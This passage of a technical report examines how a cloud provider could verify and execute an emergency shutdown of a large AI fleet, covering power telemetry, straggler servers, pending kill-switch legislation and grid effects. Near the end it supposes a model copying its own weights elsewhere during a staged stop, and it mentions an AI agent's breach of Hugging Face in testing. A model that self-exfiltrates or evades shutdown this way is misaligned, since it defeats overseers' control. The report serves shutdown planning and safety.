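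|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Only after taking the GPU back | Health tests | The reading falls between bursts of work |
| Power per GPU | Usually, through the BMC | Health tests; firmware that holds power up after work ends | Light or intermittent work |
| Power per rack | Yes | Other customers' servers | One busy server among many |
| Network traffic | Yes, at the host's network card or the switch | Monitoring and cleanup | The job fits on one server |
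| BMC power state | Yes | A virtual machine's host stays on | An old or falsified reading |
| Host's record of the guest | Yes, for virtual instances | The host agent has lost contact | The guest has ended but its GPU hasn't reset |

Network traffic is most useful for checking whether large training jobs have stopped, because their servers exchange data constantly. A sudden fall across thousands of network ports is good evidence that such a job has halted, although its GPUs may still be running a wait loop. It is much weaker evidence for a model that fits on eight GPUs, since those GPUs communicate inside the server. In a 72-GPU rack, even traffic between servers can travel through the rack's own switch trays and never reach the data-centre network.

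For a virtual instance, the best single piece of evidence is a report from the host that the guest's process has exited and every GPU has completed its reset. For bare metal, it is a reported power state of "Off" confirmed by a separate power meter. The meter matters because the baseboard management controller (BMC) both switches the power off and reports the power state.

### Idle and loaded power

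Nvidia publishes maximum power figures for its GPUs, but idle power depends on the firmware, the temperature and whether a driver has loaded. The idle figures below are rough, and those for whole servers and racks are estimates.

| Hardware | GPU, maximum | GPU, idle | Server or rack, loaded | Server or rack, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-GPU server | 700 W | About 70 W | Up to 10.2 kW | About 2 kW |
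| B200, 8-GPU server | 1,000 W | About 140 W | Up to 14.3 kW | About 3 kW |
| GB200, 72-GPU rack | 1,200 W | About 150 W | 120–130 kW | About 30 kW |

The difference in power draw, though easy to see on one server, is hard to see in the total for a whole site. If the reference fleet used H100 servers, all 12,500 would draw about 25 megawatts when idle. If 62 of them were still running at full load, the total would rise by about half a megawatt, or 2%, which power use by cooling equipment and other customers could easily hide. In a conventional rack of four servers, one server still running at full load would double the rack's power draw from about 8 kilowatts to 16.

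It is harder to judge from total power draw whether a 72-GPU rack is idle, because one busy four-GPU server might add only 5 kilowatts to an idle load of 30. The provider therefore needs to know what that particular rack draws when nothing is running. Power readings from each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) avoid this problem.

Average power is a safer test of whether a GPU is idle than single readings. Suppose a program runs an H100 at full power for ten seconds of every minute and leaves it idle for the other 50. A single reading at a random moment has an 83% chance of missing the work, and ten independent readings have a 16% chance of all missing it. The average over a minute is about 175 watts, two and a half times the idle level.

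Even an accurate check raises many false alarms when nearly every server has stopped. Suppose 62 servers are still running, 12,438 have stopped, and a power check classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would correctly flag about 61 servers as running and wrongly flag about 124 that have stopped. The operator can immediately resend the stop command to all 185, since doing so is harmless. Before cutting power to whole racks, the provider should run a second check that relies on different equipment. If that check were also 99% accurate, only one or two false alarms would remain.

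### Working through the stragglers

If 0.5% of the reference fleet's stops fail, about 62 servers with roughly 500 GPUs keep running. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the expected number still running after k attempts on N servers is

N × pᵏ

A second attempt would leave an average of 0.3 servers running, with a 27% chance that at least one remained. A third would reduce that chance to about 0.16%.

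In practice, failures are seldom independent, because whatever blocked the first command often blocks the second. Suppose that 50 of the 62 servers have temporary faults, which clear half the time on each retry, and the other 12 have crashed host agents that will never respond. After three attempts, including the first, about 25 servers would still be running, and further retries could not reduce that number below 12.

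The table compares these two cases with one in which a control-plane cell is down. It assumes that the reference fleet is spread evenly over 13 cells, so each has about 960 servers.

| Attempts | Independent failures | 12 permanent failures | One cell down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 960 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 37 | 960 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 25 | 960 |
| 6 | Almost 0 | 14 | 960 |

After two or three failed attempts, the provider should use a different route, such as the BMC. If 1% of BMCs fail for unrelated reasons, the 12 permanent failures would fall to an average of 0.12. But the two routes may share a management switch, a login service or a faulty software version. A broken switch could cut off a rack's host agents and BMCs together.

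An average failure rate doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose each of the 13 cells has a 0.5% chance of being down when the stop begins. There is a 94% chance that no cell is down and a 6% chance that at least 960 servers can't receive the command, which gives an expected number of stragglers of about 62. Independent faults would give the same average, but the number would nearly always be between 45 and 80. A few successful drills would provide little evidence about the 6% case.

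The stragglers' locations help distinguish the two kinds of fault. If 62 stragglers were scattered at random over racks of four servers, the expected number of pairs sharing a rack would be less than one. Three in one rack, or a long run with the same firmware, would suggest a common cause. Staff should sort the list by rack, cell and software version before repairing servers one by one.

The provider also needs to account for servers that don't appear on any list of failures. It should match the customer's instances against its own inventory of hosts until it has accounted for all 12,500 servers. A host that has stopped reporting should be counted as a straggler until someone has measured its power draw or cut its power.

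### What the federal bill would require

Colgan and colleagues conclude that current policy proposals on AI shutdowns focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. According to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), it also remains unclear what a kill switch would shut off and when using it would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The sponsors' draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident", such as a loss of control or interference with an instruction to shut down. The company would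 then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users and operators, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The draft sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, although an order could presumably include one.

The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Power readings and host records would be suitable evidence, but the draft gives no test for whether a system has stopped, so an auditor could accept a list of instances marked "terminated" or ask for measurements from every server.

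Much of that evidence would belong to the cloud provider, which the bill might not cover. The bill applies to companies that operate a large AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a provider that only rents servers to the developer is probably exempt. The developer would then have to confirm that the hardware was idle without being able to inspect it, unless its contract gave it access to the provider's records.

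The draft also excuses a minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. It is uncertain whether 62 servers out of 12,500 would qualify, but their GPUs could do about 357,000 GPU-hours of work in 30 days.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is less than the $27.6 million a day it would cost to rent the idle reference fleet at the price in Google's contract with SpaceX. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

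### Keeping the evidence

The duty to preserve weights and telemetry can conflict with stopping instances quickly, because terminating an instance destroys its local data. On AWS, terminating an instance by default also deletes the network disk that holds its operating system, while stopping it keeps that disk.

Model weights are often easier to save than logs, because every copy of a model serving users has the same weights and one good copy in separate storage is enough. Logs differ from server to server, so each server's logs must be copied. If each of the 12,500 servers held 50 gigabytes of logs, the total would be 625 terabytes, and copying it at a combined 100 gigabytes a second would take about an hour and 44 minutes.

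An operator who still controls the scheduler can end the jobs but leave the servers on, then copy the local data before terminating them. This works for files stored on the server, but not for a pod's temporary storage, which Kubernetes deletes along with the pod. If the operator has lost control of the machines, the provider must either cut them off from the network, which keeps the data but lets the GPUs run, or stop them immediately.

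The provider may have to preserve the evidence for weeks. Under the House of Representatives draft, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and might wait five more days for an answer. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. The company would also have 60 days from the order to petition a federal court. Oracle can reclaim a stopped bare-metal server after 48 hours, so the provider would need to suspend this kind of routine cleanup.

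### A possible test of being stopped

The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. Those standards could include a test that measures, for example, the time from when the provider receives the order until every host in the inventory is confirmed idle. For each host, either the host would confirm that the guest is gone and the GPUs have reset, or a separate meter would show that the server has no power. Power readings averaged over several minutes would also have to agree with that result.

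The test would also need a rule for servers that are slow to stop. Requiring all 12,500 servers to pass could mean waiting for a technician to reach the last one. Allowing 0.5% to fail could leave 62 working copies of a dangerous model. A compromise would be to report both the time taken to cut the whole fleet off from users and other networks and the time until the last GPU is idle, and to list the servers that were still running in between.

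### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whose colleagues have elected him chair of the House Democratic caucus from January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered an earlier breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

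Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on September 17 that the attempt failed. A blocked request doesn't defeat a bill, so the Senate could still take it up through the ordinary process. The bill may be S. 5417.

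The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave officials until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. The changes were to include a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organization verifying "on an ongoing basis" that the switch was effective. The idea came from a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026).

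The resulting recommendations would require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use that power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

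A demonstration could produce the measurements that the federal bill would seek only after an emergency. Demonstrating on a whole working fleet would be expensive. For the reference fleet on AWS, the 96-minute restart alone would waste about $1.8 million in rent at the SpaceX price. A verifier might accept a test on part of the fleet, but that wouldn't show how the control plane handles 12,500 stops at once.

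None of California's recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". The state has until May 1, 2027, to publish criteria and application procedures for the organizations that would verify a kill switch.

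## Power and cooling when a large load drops at once

Stopping a fleet also removes a large electrical load from the grid. Power companies have to match generation to demand second by second, so a stop that takes seconds is harder on their equipment than one that takes 20 minutes.

### The size of the drop

Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* that a London test cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs drew 130 kilowatts, including its servers, or about 1.35 kilowatts per GPU. *EasyRider* (2026) cites 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 1.67 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the reference fleet draws 140 megawatts, not counting the cooling plant.

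Idle servers draw roughly a fifth of their full power, so ending the jobs would remove about 112 megawatts, and switching the servers off would remove the other 28. For simplicity, the table treats a stopped server as drawing nothing.

| How the fleet stops | Time | How fast the load falls | Computation done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced stop of every host | 10 s | 14 MW a second | About 140 GPU-hours |
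| Grouped terminations at AWS's default limits | 9 min 35 s | 11 MW at once, then 13 MW a minute | About 7,300 GPU-hours |
| Even ramp | 20 min | 7 MW a minute | About 16,700 GPU-hours |

The last two rows apply to a fleet serving a model. A synchronous training job halts when it loses one server, and its waiting GPUs draw little more power than idle ones. If an operator terminated the servers over 20 minutes, most of the load would still disappear within the first training step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's system.

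Hardware faults also halt such jobs, so drops like this may already reach the grid around a large training site several times an hour, unless the site has equipment or software that prevents it.

### Virginia, July 2024 and July 2026

The best evidence on sudden load losses comes from data centres that left the grid by accident. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Protection equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

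About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power, 1,260 megawatts of it at the third voltage dip. Some data centres had controls that counted dips and, after three in a minute, moved the site to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. That load stayed off the grid for hours.

Generator speed is tied to the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America. When load disappears, the turbines still receive the same steam or gas, so they speed up until their governors reduce the supply. In 2024 the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. It peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

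If grid frequency rises in proportion to the lost load, stopping the reference fleet would raise it by about 0.004 hertz, a negligible change for a large grid. But a fleet of a million GPUs draws 1,400 megawatts, nearly as much load as the grid lost in the 2024 incident.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, reports that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected first. The resulting rise in voltage led a second group of data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes; the limit is 30 minutes. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that the frequency spike was visible across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that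 covers most of eastern North America.

The second wave matters for an emergency stop because data centres tend to cluster. Switching off one very large site could raise the local voltage enough to push nearby data centres onto backup power. The reference fleet is less than a twentieth the size of the first wave in 2026, so switching it off would probably not have this effect on its own, but only a study of the local network could confirm that.

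### Sites with their own generators

The same drop is far more serious at a site that runs on its own generators without a grid connection. The frequency initially rises at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost load, S the combined rating of the generators, and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose the site has 200 megawatts of generators with an inertia constant of four seconds. Losing 140 megawatts raises the frequency at 60 × 140 / (2 × 4 × 200) = 5.25 hertz a second. It would pass 61.8 hertz, the point above which PJM's draft rules let a data centre disconnect, in about a third of a second.

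Generator governors may not respond fast enough to a sudden drop in load, and protection systems could then shut the generators down. The rest of the site, including the cooling pumps and the management network the operator needs to stop instances that are still running, would then depend on batteries. Generators already at minimum output also can't reduce it any further, according to POWER Magazine.

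A battery with enough spare capacity could absorb the surplus. To spread the fleet's drop evenly over 20 minutes, it would have to store 140 MW × (20/60) h / 2, or about 23 megawatt-hours, and start charging at 140 megawatts almost instantly. Backup batteries in data centres are normally used instead to supply the servers until a generator starts.

### What grid rules require

In September 2025, NERC recommended practices for connecting large loads. It found from the replies that power companies generally lacked adequate procedures. Their planning studies had not shown the load losses, according to NERC (2026). On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, at Level 3, which was the third in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

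The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. Three would help with an emergency stop. Planners should ask each site for its fastest expected fall in load, in megawatts a minute. They should study what happens if many such loads drop together, including drops that customers start themselves. Grid operators should set up direct communication with the sites. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for not taking the actions. The actions are urgent because these drops in load happen in seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

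In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file the first mandatory standards for computational loads by the end of 2026 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). In an earlier order, which PJM (2026) quotes, FERC expressed concern that PJM's tariff sets no ramp rate for large loads. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

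PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would require sites of 50 megawatts or more, including the reference fleet, to stay connected through brief disturbances. It would also restrict the dip counters that caused most of the load loss in 2024. The draft prohibits "involuntary block loss of load" during such disturbances. This does not appear to cover a deliberate emergency stop, though a local utility may set stricter terms, including a ramp limit.

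### Power swings during training

Utilities also worry about repeated swings in load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains how synchronous training causes them. GPUs draw close to their maximum power while calculating, but can fall close to idle when they pause to exchange results or save a checkpoint. Because they do this together, the load of a whole site can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts, at intervals ranging from less than a second to tens of seconds.

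A power swing is most dangerous when its frequency matches a natural frequency of the grid or its generators. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators between about 1 and 2.5 hertz. The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 hertz upwards and can crack from metal fatigue. In January 2019, one faulty generating unit in Florida, whose output swung by about 200 megawatts, set off oscillations that ended only when its operators took it out of service.

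A utility may therefore limit how fast a site's load can rise or fall, how far it can vary over short periods, and how much of the variation can lie in a sensitive frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz. One emergency stop is a single step, so it carries less risk of resonance than weeks of training, but a badly paced stop could bring the risk closer to that of training. If a provider forced off 1,000 hosts every ten seconds, the load would fall in 11-megawatt steps at 0.1 hertz, the lower edge of that band. Spreading the same commands evenly avoids this without making the stop take longer.

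Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Software can give the GPUs extra calculations whenever the real work pauses. Their program, Firefly, can hold a GPU at full power and slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and needs the customer's cooperation.
- GPU firmware can enforce a minimum power level and limit how fast power changes. In a simulation with the minimum set at 90% of the GPU's rated power, it used 10.5% more energy.
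- Capacitors or batteries in each rack can charge during pauses and discharge during calculations. They waste little energy, but handling a full shutdown would take far more storage than normal training needs.

They recommend combining rack storage with one of the GPU methods. They also propose a system that would detect dangerous oscillations and respond first by slowing the GPUs. If that failed, it would cut circuits, an abrupt disconnection they accept as a last resort even though their aim is a steady load.

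### GPUs that draw power after the work ends

Nvidia introduced the firmware method with its GB200 systems. A setting called the stop delay determines how long a GPU stays at the minimum power level after its work ends. Power then falls at a set rate. At one watt a second, a GB200 GPU would take about 15 minutes to go from 1,080 watts, 90% of its maximum, to an idle level of 150 watts. The load from 100,000 of these GPUs would fall by 6 megawatts a minute.

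The newer GB300 version includes a "power burner", hardware that keeps using electricity when a job ends abruptly and then gradually reduces its draw, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Capacitors in its power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, enough for about 46 milliseconds at 1.4 kilowatts. They can smooth power swings during training, but only the burner can soften the drop when a job shuts down.

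The burner lets an operator end the dangerous computation at once and still reduce the load gradually. It does no work for the customer, but the GPU will look busy to anyone checking power readings. The method works only while the servers stay on, so an operator would end the jobs first, wait for the load to taper off, and then power off the servers.

An intruder could complicate this because a software driver controls the burner, and on a virtual instance that driver normally runs in the guest. Killing the guest or resetting its GPUs might end the taper early, and cutting the server's power certainly would. The cloud provider can program the GB200 settings from outside the guest, so it could at least choose the ramp in advance. It should also test how forcing a host to stop affects the ramp.

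Smoothing software, by contrast, may keep drawing power after a training job stops. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes an "always-on" smoother, used on a region-scale training cluster, that draws up to 800 watts. If that figure is per GPU, the reference fleet could keep drawing 80 megawatts until someone stopped the smoother too.

### Liquid cooling

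Water or another coolant carries heat away from the chips in dense GPU racks. To remove 130 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 10 °C, a rack needs about 3.1 litres of water a second. If its load falls to 30 kilowatts and the flow stays the same, the water warms by only 2.3 °C.

A sudden drop in load leaves the cooling plant with far more capacity than it needs, though the chips are in no danger because they are producing less heat. Chillers may shut down and need several minutes before they can restart. If the controls respond too slowly, the coolant can become cold enough for moisture to condense on the pipes. Reducing the load gradually gives pumps and valves time to adjust, but good controls should also be able to handle a sudden stop.

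Cutting the cooling first would be much worse, because chips at full power can overheat within seconds or minutes once the coolant stops moving. An operator switching off whole sections of a building should switch off the pumps last and keep them running during any taper, because the burner turns electricity into heat.

### How fast operators have cut power on command

Several trials have tested how quickly AI clusters can reduce their load when a utility asks. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in May 2025, in which software from Emerald AI cut the power of 256 GPUs by 25% and held it at that level for three hours. The software slowed some jobs by limiting GPU power and paused others. The local utilities asked for the reduction to take 15 minutes, and at that pace a complete stop would take an hour.

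Power fell much faster in the London trial, which Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* dates to December 2025. In one test, based on a lightning strike that disrupted the British grid in 2019, the cluster received no warning and cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power by 40% in about a minute. It met all of the more than 200 power targets that the grid partners set over five days. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) reports power changes within seconds using a different method, sending users' questions to models that need less power.

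For the reference fleet, the 40-second result would mean shedding 42 megawatts at about one megawatt a second. The software was also protecting high-priority jobs, which an emergency stop would not have to do. But 96 GPUs are less than a thousandth of the fleet, and the trials were designed to reduce power, not cut it to zero. They suggest that a provider with software already on every server could start a controlled ramp-down in well under a minute, but they provide little evidence about machines whose users are resisting.

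A power limit is also a poor substitute for a stop. GPUs running at lower power still run the model, only more slowly.

### An immediate or a staged stop

If a utility lets the load fall by at most R megawatts a minute, a fleet drawing P megawatts needs at least P/R minutes to ramp down to zero. At a limit of 20 megawatts a minute, the reference fleet would need at least seven minutes and a million GPUs at least 70.

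The risk of shutting down gradually depends on what the workload can do in the meantime. Suppose that when the shutdown begins, a model starts copying a terabyte of its own weights to another site at 10 gigabits a second, which takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds. Stopping every server within ten seconds would interrupt the copy at about 1%. If the servers were stopped in random order at an even rate over 20 minutes, the server sending the copy would have a one-in-three chance of running long enough to finish.

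The operator could prevent this by first cutting the fleet off from outside networks, or by first stopping the suspect servers if it knew which they were. After either step, the main cost of a 20-minute ramp would be its 16,700 GPU-hours, worth about $190,000 at the price in Google's contract with SpaceX.

The case for immediately stopping a 140-megawatt load on a large grid is strong. That is about a tenth of the load Virginia lost in 2024 without serious harm, and a fault in the site's substation could remove it just as suddenly. The provider should call the grid operator, but it doesn't need to wait for permission unless its connection agreement requires that.

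A ramp is easier to justify at a site that runs on its own generators, or for a fleet of around a million GPUs on one part of the grid, because a failure there could cut power to hospitals and homes or shut down the equipment needed to finish the stop. Even then, the provider should ramp down the electrical load rather than the computation if it can. With a burner or a large battery, it can end every job at once and let the load fall over several minutes. Without either, it should settle with the utility, before an emergency, how much damage to the power system it would risk to stop the model sooner.

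Nvidia says generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, so a provider that stopped the fleet, even by mistake, would have to return it to full power gradually to be safe.
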